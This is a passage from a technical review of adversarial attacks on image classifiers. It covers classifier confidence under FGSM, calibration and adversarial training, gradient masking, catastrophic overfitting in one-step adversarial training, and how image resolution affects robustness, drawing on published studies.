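| 8 | −4 | 1.8% | 98.2%, wrong |

As an attack moves an image across a two-class classifier's decision boundary, the probability of the true class keeps falling, while confidence in the predicted class drops to 50% and then rises again. An attack that stops as soon as the predicted class changes, such as DeepFool, therefore leaves the classifier barely more than 50% confident in its error. FGSM takes its full step regardless, so it can move an image far past the boundary.

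### Confidence under FGSM

On MNIST at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues report an average confidence of 79.3% for the softmax classifier and 97.6% for the maxout network. On CIFAR-10, their convolutional maxout network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the incorrect labels.

It is unclear whether the MNIST averages cover all attacked images or only the misclassified ones, but this makes little difference because both classifiers got most attacked digits wrong. Even if 97.6% were the average confidence over all attacked images, the average confidence on the misclassified ones would be at least 97.3%. The CIFAR-10 figure could be either the probability of the predicted class or the total for all nine wrong classes, in which case confidence in the predicted class was somewhat lower.

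The softmax classifier made more errors than the maxout network on the same digits and at the same budget, but was less confident in them. Training on attacked digits reduced the maxout network's error rate to 17.9%, and its average confidence on the remaining errors was 81.4%. Training on random noise instead left that confidence at 97.3% or 97.8%, depending on the type of noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class a high score only near a learned centre. The network misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A softmax over ten classes always gives the top class at least 10%, so the RBF network's confidence must come from a different kind of output and is not directly comparable with softmax confidence.

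In the best-known ImageNet example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, GoogLeNet classified a picture of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence and the attacked version as a gibbon with 99.3%. The gibbon's probability was at most 42.3% before the attack, so its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rose from at most −0.3 to about 5. These figures come from one image and are not an average over ImageNet. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a less extreme example, in which a Samoyed recognised with 40.1% confidence becomes an "Eskimo", presumably the dog breed, with 76% at ε = 0.03.

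Two studies tracked confidence as the FGSM budget grew. One of them, *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (2020), found that on MNIST, confidence in the wrong class rose towards the network's average confidence on ordinary test digits. That average was 0.98 for a standard network and 0.56 for a "Gauss network", whose confidence reflects how typical an image is of its class.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) is a far larger study. It recorded the confidence of 6,466 network designs, each trained separately on three datasets, at FGSM budgets that included a range from 0.1/255 to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the networks became less confident in their correct answers as the budget grew. Their confidence in wrong classes rose at first, then fell beyond a certain budget.

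The two-class example does not predict this later fall. One possible reason is that the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide over a longer step. Another is that a larger budget adds images that have only just crossed a boundary, and these lower the average.

True-class confidence is easiest to recover from the reported loss, which is the average of −log p_y. Podder and Ghosh report a loss of 3.08 for their MNIST network under FGSM, which corresponds to a geometric mean true-class confidence of 4.6%. Their CIFAR-10 loss of 6.35 corresponds to 0.17%, although accuracy under attack was about the same on the two datasets. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were larger than the stated budget allows, so this difference can't safely be attributed to the colour images. For CIFAR-100, the reported image quality implies an MSE of 0.126, more than twelve times the maximum possible at ε = 0.1.

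Networks can also be confident in wrong answers without any attack. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on the unaltered test images it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to their CIFAR-10 network, which assigned more than 50% probability to some class on 93.4% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4% on those images. A wrong-class confidence of 96.6% under FGSM is high, but part of it reflects how confident such networks are on almost any input.

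### Changing confidence without changing any answer

If every logit in the two-class example doubles, the original margin becomes 8 and confidence rises from 98.2% to 99.97%. The same attacked image now has a margin of −8, so the classifier gives 99.97% to the wrong class. Doubling the logits doesn't change which class has the higher logit on any image, so the boundary between the classes and the minimum distortion stay the same.

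Doubling the logits of a two-class classifier multiplies every entry of the loss gradient by the same positive number, so FGSM produces the same attacked image unless rounding turns the gradient into zero. With more classes, doubling changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient, so FGSM may step in a slightly different direction. The classifier still predicts the same class for any given image. Confidence alone therefore cannot measure vulnerability, because rescaling the logits can raise or lower it without making the classifier any easier or harder to fool.

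Temperature scaling, a common method for making confidence more realistic, divides all logits by a constant T. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) compares this method to defensive distillation, a defence that also changed the softmax temperature and gave "a false sense of security" before other researchers defeated it.

Confidence can also hide differences between attacks. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength* (2018) points out that, with limited decimal precision, the softmax eventually rounds to exactly 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic this happens at a two-class margin of about 17, so margins of 20 and 200 give the same output. An attack can also raise several wrong logits together. If two wrong classes have logits of 30 and all others have 0, each of the two gets 50%, even though the true class's logit is 30 lower. The 2018 study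 produced such images for ResNet-50, with higher logits but lower confidence.

### What 1,000 classes change

With K classes, the top class must have a probability of at least 1/K, which is 10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but 0.1% for ImageNet. In the panda figure, for example, GoogLeNet classified the perturbation by itself as a nematode with only 8.2% confidence.

If the top logit leads every other logit by the same margin m, then

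confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m))

| Lead over every other class | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 74.9% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.4% |

To reach 98.2% confidence, the lead has to be 6.2 with ten classes and 10.9 with 1,000. The difference is smaller for real photographs, since most of the 999 other classes usually have very low logits. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, the 1,000-class classifier behaves much like a two-class one.

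Similar classes can lower the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. When FGSM lowers the probability of one breed of dog, the lost probability may be split among several other breeds. The classifier might give 40%, 35% and 20% to three wrong breeds, so its confidence in the error is only 40% even though the attack has pushed the true class almost to zero. An average wrong-class confidence of 60% on ImageNet would therefore not mean the same as 60% on digits.

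### Calibration and adversarial training

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. If a classifier classifies every attacked image with 90% confidence but gets only 30% right, its ECE is 0.6.

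In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They attacked the networks with PGD and with Squares, which tries random changes without using gradients. They did not test FGSM, so their results are only indirect evidence about one-step attacks.

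The adversarially trained networks were less confident in their wrong answers, and generally less confident even on unaltered images. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a few CIFAR-10 networks, Grabinski and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

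| Network and training | AUC, no attack | AUC, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18 variant, FGSM training and modified downsampling | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An AUC of 0.09 means that rejecting the least confident answers would mostly remove correct ones. However, the ordinary networks get few PGD images right, so this value may be based on a small number of correct answers. Under Squares, the AUC of the two ordinary networks was still 0.83 and 0.91. Squares stops when the answer changes, which leaves images near the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss. This probably explains much of the difference.

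The AUC is more useful here than average confidence, because doubling the logits of a two-class classifier raises its average confidence without changing which answers it is more confident in. Logit scale also affects comparisons between real networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, one design that normalises the features and the weights of the softmax layer had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues note that such changes do not necessarily improve calibration.

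Their ECE figures are harder to use. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, ECE averaged 0.68 for ordinary networks and 0.27 for adversarially trained ones, but the ordinary networks also averaged 0.67 without an attack. Most of them classified 87% to 96% of unaltered images correctly, so with confidence near 100%, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy should be about 0.04 to 0.13. The figures may instead give the largest gap at any confidence level, which the general formula for ECE also allows.

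On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the order reverses, with an ECE of 0.22 for ordinary networks and 0.23 for adversarially trained ones. Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret below 50% accuracy. A classifier that is always wrong with 20% confidence has an ECE of 0.2, so it looks better calibrated than one that is right half the time with 80% confidence.

For ImageNet, the authors had only five adversarially trained networks and one ordinary ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to zero under PGD at 4/255. The adversarially trained networks again had lower wrong-class confidence and lower ECE, but the authors consider the sample too small to generalise from.

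More recent work treats calibration as a separate target for attack and defence. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that change the confidence but not the predicted class. In the two-class example, shifting the margin from 4 to 0.1 lowers confidence from 98.2% to 52.5% without reducing accuracy. *CalCErt* (2026) makes the same point for medical images, where doctors may act on the confidence as well as the diagnosis. It also proposes a way to certify calibration against any perturbation within an ℓ2 budget.

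Accuracy and calibration can still improve together. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) used a strong set of attacks at 2/255 to test defences for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text. The paper's own defence had the highest accuracy under attack and a lower ECE than the existing methods it was compared with.

### Does input dimension affect confidence?

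None of these studies isolates the effect of input dimension on confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues' two maxout networks had nearly the same confidence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values. But the networks and perturbation budgets also differed, and the only ImageNet confidence figure is for a single image of a panda.

Jung and colleagues used the same network designs and FGSM budgets on all their datasets, which removes two of these problems. Their third dataset, after CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, consists of 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. It has the smallest images and the most classes, and its pictures also differ from those in the CIFAR datasets. They plot the change in confidence only for CIFAR-10.

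Confidence can differ between datasets even when the input dimension is the same. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, but Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary networks were less confident on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to the harder task. The confidence of adversarially trained networks differed less between the two datasets.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of dimension because it attacks classifiers at several resolutions of each dataset, but it measures the smallest MSE that PGD needs to cause an error, not confidence. A similar experiment on confidence would have to control the logit scale, for example by adjusting the temperature so that average confidence on unaltered images is the same at every resolution. Otherwise, a network trained on larger images could look more confident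 under attack only because its logits are larger.

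## When a one-step attack understates how vulnerable a classifier is

FGSM tries only one corner of the box of allowed images, so it can fail even when another point in the box would fool the classifier. The problem is worst for some networks trained on one-step attacks. These networks classify most one-step adversarial images correctly but almost none of the images an iterative attack produces.

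### How a longer step can do less damage

FGSM relies on the loss rising at its initial rate along the whole step, but the loss surface of a deep network is curved. Let t be the length of the step in units of 1/255, and suppose that the loss rises by

gain = t − 0.2t²

The first term is the rise in loss that FGSM predicts, and the second is the effect of curvature. This example uses the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit as the loss, because cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.

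| Step t | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −4.8 |

The gain peaks at 1.25 when t = 2.5, but a step of 8 lowers the loss by 4.8, which helps the classifier. If the true class leads by 1 before the attack, any step between about 1.4 and 3.6 changes the predicted class, while a step of 8 increases the true class's lead to 5.8. The classifier is still vulnerable at a budget of 8/255, because that budget also allows a step of 2.5/255. An attacker could find this smaller step by trying several step lengths or by using an iterative attack.

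If the curve is quadratic, a second gradient is enough to locate the peak. In the example, the slope is 1 at the start and 0.6 after a trial step of 1, so it reaches zero after a step of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive a general rule of this kind:

best step = α / (1 − s·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

Here g is the gradient at the original image, s is the vector of its signs, and g′ is the gradient after a trial step of length α. If the ratio s·g′ / ‖g‖₁ is 1 or more, the loss rises along s at least as steeply after the trial step as at the original image, so the attacker should use the full budget.

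### The ImageNet plateau

Curvature probably explains why FGSM does little more damage to photographs at 16/255 than at 2/255. The clearest evidence comes from the one-step attack towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues found that an undefended Inception v3 was 27.2% accurate under this attack at 8/255 and 29.5% accurate at 16/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the classifier can't be less vulnerable at the larger limit. The attack must therefore have missed some adversarial images at 16/255.

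They also ran iterative attacks with steps of 1/255, using two or three steps at the smallest budget and 20 at the largest. The table gives top-1 accuracy for ordinary training and for adversarial training on the one-step least-likely-class attack:

| Attack | Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, towards least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
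| One-step, towards least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from true class | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, away from true class | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

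For the undefended network, the plateau disappears when the attack towards the least likely class takes many steps. Almost every photograph has an adversarial version within 16/255, so the plateau reflects a limit of the one-step attack. Iterative attacks can also miss adversarial images, since the one that steps away from the true class still left accuracy at 26%.

At very large budgets, the perturbation also causes errors by destroying the image content. The near-zero accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues found at 128/255 therefore does not mean that the linear approximation had become accurate again. Testing random-sign perturbations of the same size would show how many of the errors come from lost image content rather than from the gradient.

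Under the one-step attack alone, the adversarially trained network looks almost immune, because its accuracy is only three to four points below the 77.6% it reaches on unaltered photographs. Under the iterative form of the same attack, its accuracy falls from 29.1% at a perturbation size of 2/255 to 1.5% at 16/255. This is six points higher than the ordinarily trained network's accuracy at the smallest size and at most two points higher at the others. The iterative attack that pushes images away from their true class does slightly more damage to the adversarially trained network than to the ordinarily trained one.

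The network remained vulnerable to iterative attacks even though it had trained on a range of step lengths. Kurakin and colleagues drew a random budget of up to 16/255 for each training image, since networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget. Doubling the network's width brought accuracy under one-step attacks close to accuracy on unaltered photographs, but accuracy under iterative attacks still did not come close.

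### Label leaking

A network can be more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested Inception v3 with FGSM, it correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images, but 86.2% of attacked ones at 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255.

They attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of signs it adds to the image depends on that label. Suppose the attack usually brightened one corner of a cat picture and darkened the same corner of a dog picture. A network trained on such images could learn to tell cats from dogs by that corner alone. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not.

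The effect disappeared when both training and testing used the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered photographs and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

Label leaking had a much smaller effect on MNIST digits than on ImageNet photographs. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained and found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The network still made more errors on attacked digits than on unaltered ones, so nobody had noticed the leak. On ImageNet, the network misclassified at least 12% of the photographs when they were unaltered but classified them correctly after an attack at ε = 8/255.

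Part of this contrast comes from the difference in starting accuracy. A digit classifier with a 1% error rate has only 100 wrong answers for a leak to correct, whereas the ImageNet network misclassified nearly a quarter of the photographs. The comparison therefore does not show that leaking increases with image size.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing the gradient with the network's prediction instead of the true label. This stops the attack from revealing the true label on images that the network misclassifies. On images it classifies correctly, the two labels are the same, so the network could still recover its original prediction from the perturbation. An attack that targets another class avoids this problem.

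### Gradient masking

Even when no label leaks, training on one-step attacks can produce misleadingly high accuracy. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can do well on its training attack in two ways. It can become hard to fool anywhere in the box, or its loss can become so curved near each image that the gradient points to a corner of the box that doesn't fool the network. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial images still exist but the gradient no longer helps to find them.

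On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, where they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The average gradient norm was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the gradient had not vanished.

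Tramèr and colleagues then designed a one-step attack that starts from a random point near the image:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′))

It still computes only one gradient, but does so away from the sharply curved region around the original image. With α = ε/2, the two moves cancel on about half the pixel values and add up to ε on the rest. The final perturbation is therefore about 30% shorter than FGSM's in ℓ2 norm, yet it usually causes more errors:

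| Network | Training | Error, ordinary one-step | Error, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Adversarial | 26.6% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ImageNet | Ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ImageNet | Adversarial | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Ordinary | 64.7% | 69.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Adversarial | 2.2% | 14.8% |
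| Fully connected, MNIST | Ordinary | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adversarial | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The ImageNet attacks used a budget of 16/256 and stepped towards the least likely class. The MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, made with the predicted label instead of the true one to avoid label leaking. On both datasets, the random start made the biggest difference to adversarially trained networks.

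On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the attack with a random start caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, which caused an error rate of 58.3%. A random first step was therefore more effective than a step based on the gradient at the original image.

One MNIST network, which ignored a random share of the pixels during training, was an exception. Its error was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% with the random start. Without the random deletion, the same design had an error of 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% with the random start, so the network that looked better under FGSM was much easier to fool.

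Transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, also suggested that the one-step attack understated vulnerability. Images made to fool an undefended Inception v4 caused an error of 36.3% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 26.6% for images made with Inception v3's own gradient. An attacker who knows a network's weights should be able to do at least as well as one who does not.

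Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on perturbations computed from other, fixed networks, because a network can't weaken those attacks by changing its own loss surface. This reduced Inception ResNet v2's worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, but the network stayed vulnerable to iterative attacks that used its own gradients. An MNIST network trained instead on their random-start attack classified over 90% of random-start images correctly, but only 18.0% of the images from a 20-step iterative attack.

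### Catastrophic overfitting

During one-step adversarial training, a network can lose nearly all its robustness within one epoch. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255 in which accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so someone who monitored only FGSM would have thought the network's robustness had roughly doubled.

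The collapse coincides with a sharp rise in curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. They also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

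After a collapse, the step length can matter, as in the example of t − 0.2t². Teymourian and colleagues show a collapsed network whose accuracy under FGSM drops sharply at 2/255 but is high at 6/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "abnormal adversarial examples" for training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, and reports that a few of them appear before the collapse.

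Wong and colleagues found that starting each training attack from a random point in the box could prevent the collapse. Their results for CIFAR-10, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts at 8/255, were:

| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
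| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

They suggested that random starts help because training then includes perturbations from the whole box, not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every perturbation in ten-step PGD training to a corner. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6% with this restriction and 50.5% without it, so the variety was not necessary.

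Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping to the box, its expected ℓ2 norm is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start, ε = 8/255 and a step α of 10/255, the average perturbation is about 7/255 per pixel value, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. Curvature affects a shorter step less. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reduced the plain FGSM step to 7/255 and stopped training early, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with random starts and 36.4% with the full step. Random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy at 10/255 was zero.

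Teymourian and colleagues emphasize variety more. Their method, SORA, estimates curvature from gradients that training already computes, uses it to set a maximum step length, and then draws a random length below that maximum for each pixel value. But in their test on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, adapting the step to the curvature mattered far more than randomness. Removing the curvature-based maximum lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random lengths lowered it only to 45.4%.

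Other remedies change the loss or the weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalized differences between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. This prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content, and proposes steering training back towards informative features.

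Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, keeps a running average of the weights and resets the model to that average when accuracy under a ten-step attack drops by more than eight points. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so the training loss gave almost no signal to correct the drift. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

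### Does the collapse depend on image size?

The dataset matters even when image size does not change. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the same size, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step training performed comparably to PGD training for perturbations up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on SVHN.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet experiments, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, which suggests that collapse does not depend only on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, ε√d. If it did, using images with ten times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture would lower the limit from 6/255 to about 2/255, because they reach the same norm at about a third of the budget, and the ImageNet images were larger than that. At 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the opposite of what they saw on CIFAR-10.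 They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

Results at 8/255 also vary with image content. Teymourian and colleagues trained the same network design on medical images from PathMNIST and on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Training with N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise, gave an accuracy under AutoAttack of 1.9% on the medical images and 15.5% on the photographs. Training with SORA gave 35.5% and 18.6%. N-FGSM therefore failed on medical images that SORA could partly defend. Teymourian and colleagues point to PathMNIST's fine textures, similar classes and uneven class sizes as an explanation.

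Digits are unusual because rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 is a simple defence. Tramèr and colleagues note that over 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding removes most of a perturbation of 0.3. An ordinary network with rounded inputs had an error of at most 11.4% under an iterative attack. One-step training may work on digits more because their pixels are mostly close to black or white than because the images have few pixels. All these comparisons change more than image size, so they cannot isolate its effect.

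### Checks for a one-step result

A claim of robustness needs a stronger attack at the same budget, with many steps rather than a few and several starting points. On a collapsed network, Pan found that accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack defeated the network. In another run, accuracy under the ten-step attack stayed high on the validation images even though robustness on the test images had collapsed. It is therefore safer to combine different attacks, including transferred ones and ones that need no gradients, and to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

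A one-step result is suspicious, even before anyone runs another attack, if accuracy is higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones or rises with the perturbation budget. If a random start or another network's gradient does more damage than the network's own gradient, gradient masking is likely. Repeating the attack without the true label can reveal whether the original perturbation leaked that label to the classifier.

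A budget of 0.5 tests the attack itself, because it is large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give the same answer for all of these identical images, so with ten equally common classes, a perfect attack would leave an accuracy of at most 10%. Higher accuracy means that the attack is failing to find adversarial images that exist.

For small networks, exact verification with mixed-integer linear programming can replace the search for a better attack, because it can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the classification. Wong and colleagues used it to verify 96.8% accuracy at ε = 0.1 for an MNIST network trained with random-start one-step attacks, close to the 97.5% measured under PGD. Verification required too much computation at ε = 0.3 and for networks trained on larger datasets, so robustness claims for photographs still depend mainly on how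 hard researchers have tried to break the classifier.

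## Changing image resolution while keeping the pictures the same

To test whether image size itself matters, researchers take one set of pictures and change the number of pixels. Some enlarge small images by copying pixels, which adds input values but no information. Others shrink large photographs, which also removes detail. In most of these experiments, smaller changes per pixel are enough to fool ordinarily trained networks as the images get larger. But this effect is not inevitable, and adversarial training removes it in some experiments.

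### Copying every pixel into a block

Suppose a classifier recognises 28×28 digits, and we replace every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the digits become 56×56 and the input dimension d rises from 784 to 3,136. One way to classify the enlarged digits is to average each block back into a single pixel and run the original classifier on the result. On unperturbed digits, this gives the same answers as the original classifier.

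An attacker can now change each pixel of a block separately, but if no pixel changes by more than ε, the block's average cannot change by more than ε either. Averaging a perturbation that fools the large classifier over each block therefore gives one that fools the small classifier and is no larger in ℓ∞ norm. Conversely, an attacker can take a perturbation that fools the small classifier, copy each of its values into a whole block, and fool the large classifier with the same ε, so the minimum ℓ∞ distortion is the same for both classifiers.

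The ℓ2 norm behaves differently. Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the changes within one block, where n = b². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far they can move the average:

((δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n)² ≤ (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n

Adding this up over all blocks shows that averaging makes a perturbation's ℓ2 norm at least b times smaller. For example, changing all four pixels of a 2×2 block by 0.04 moves the average by 0.04, while changing one pixel by 0.08 has the same ℓ2 norm but moves the average by only 0.02. Copying a perturbation into blocks repeats each entry b² times, so its norm becomes exactly b times larger. The minimum ℓ2 distortion therefore grows by a factor of b.

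For a digit with a minimum distortion of 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm and 1.5 in ℓ2 norm, the results are:

| Image size | d | Minimum ℓ∞ distortion | Minimum ℓ2 distortion | MSE of the ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 784 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.0029 |
| 56×56 | 3,136 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.0029 |
| 112×112 | 12,544 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.0029 |

FGSM also works as well as before. Each pixel in a b × b block contributes 1/b² of the block's average, so its gradient entry is gᵢ/b², where gᵢ is the entry for the original pixel. The signs stay the same, and the absolute values of the b² entries in each block sum to |gᵢ|, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm is also unchanged. FGSM therefore produces an enlarged copy of the original attacked digit, and the classifier produces the same output for both.

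*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extends this argument from one classifier to all possible ones. If no classifier of small digits can protect more than a certain share of the images in a class against ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, then no classifier of the enlarged digits can protect more than that share against perturbations of size bε, and the reverse also holds. Anyone with a classifier that beat the limit on enlarged digits could also beat it on small digits by enlarging them before classifying them.

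The theorem covers enlarged copies, but a real high-resolution photograph contains detail that averaging destroys. A classifier that shrinks photographs first can keep the small classifier's robustness per pixel, but it has only the small classifier's accuracy. The argument doesn't establish what ordinary training produces, because a network trained on enlarged images doesn't have to average the blocks.

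### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST digits at 28×28, 56×56 and 112×112, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger inputs. They attacked the classifiers with PGD and measured the perturbations in ℓ2 norm. After ordinary training, the classifiers for the larger images were much easier to fool.

This result is worse than it may seem, because the averaging classifier needs four times the ℓ2 perturbation at 112×112 that it needs at 28×28. A trained network that needed the same ℓ2 perturbation at both sizes would tolerate only a quarter as much change per pixel at 112×112 as at 28×28, and the ordinarily trained networks tolerated even less than that.

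Adversarial training reversed the order, so networks for larger images withstood larger ℓ2 perturbations. The curve of errors against ℓ2 perturbation size was twice as wide at 56×56 as at 28×28, and twice as wide again at 112×112. The networks therefore tolerated about the same change per pixel at all three sizes, as they would with averaging. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the extra vulnerability after ordinary training comes from weak training, not from a limit that larger images impose.

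Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have nearly the same input dimension (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The number of pixel values can't explain this gap. They attribute it mainly to image complexity, on the theory that classes spread over more varied images are harder to protect.

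The comparison supports that explanation but does not rule out others. CIFAR-10 images have colour and many intermediate brightness levels, while most pixels of a digit are close to black or white, so small perturbations are easy to remove. The enlarged digits also contain only 784 original pixel values, each repeated four times. A fairer test of complexity would vary the images' content while keeping their colours, contrast and amount of independent detail the same.

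### Enlarged CIFAR-10 images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar test with colour images. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate convolutional network for each size and each strength of adversarial training. From the smallest to the largest images, d grows 64-fold, from 3,072 to 196,608, and √d grows eightfold.

A filter that covers three pixels spans a much smaller part of a 256-pixel picture than of a 32-pixel one. The filters for the larger images therefore read points 2, 4 or 8 times as far apart, so that each filter covered a similar part of the picture at every size. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters.

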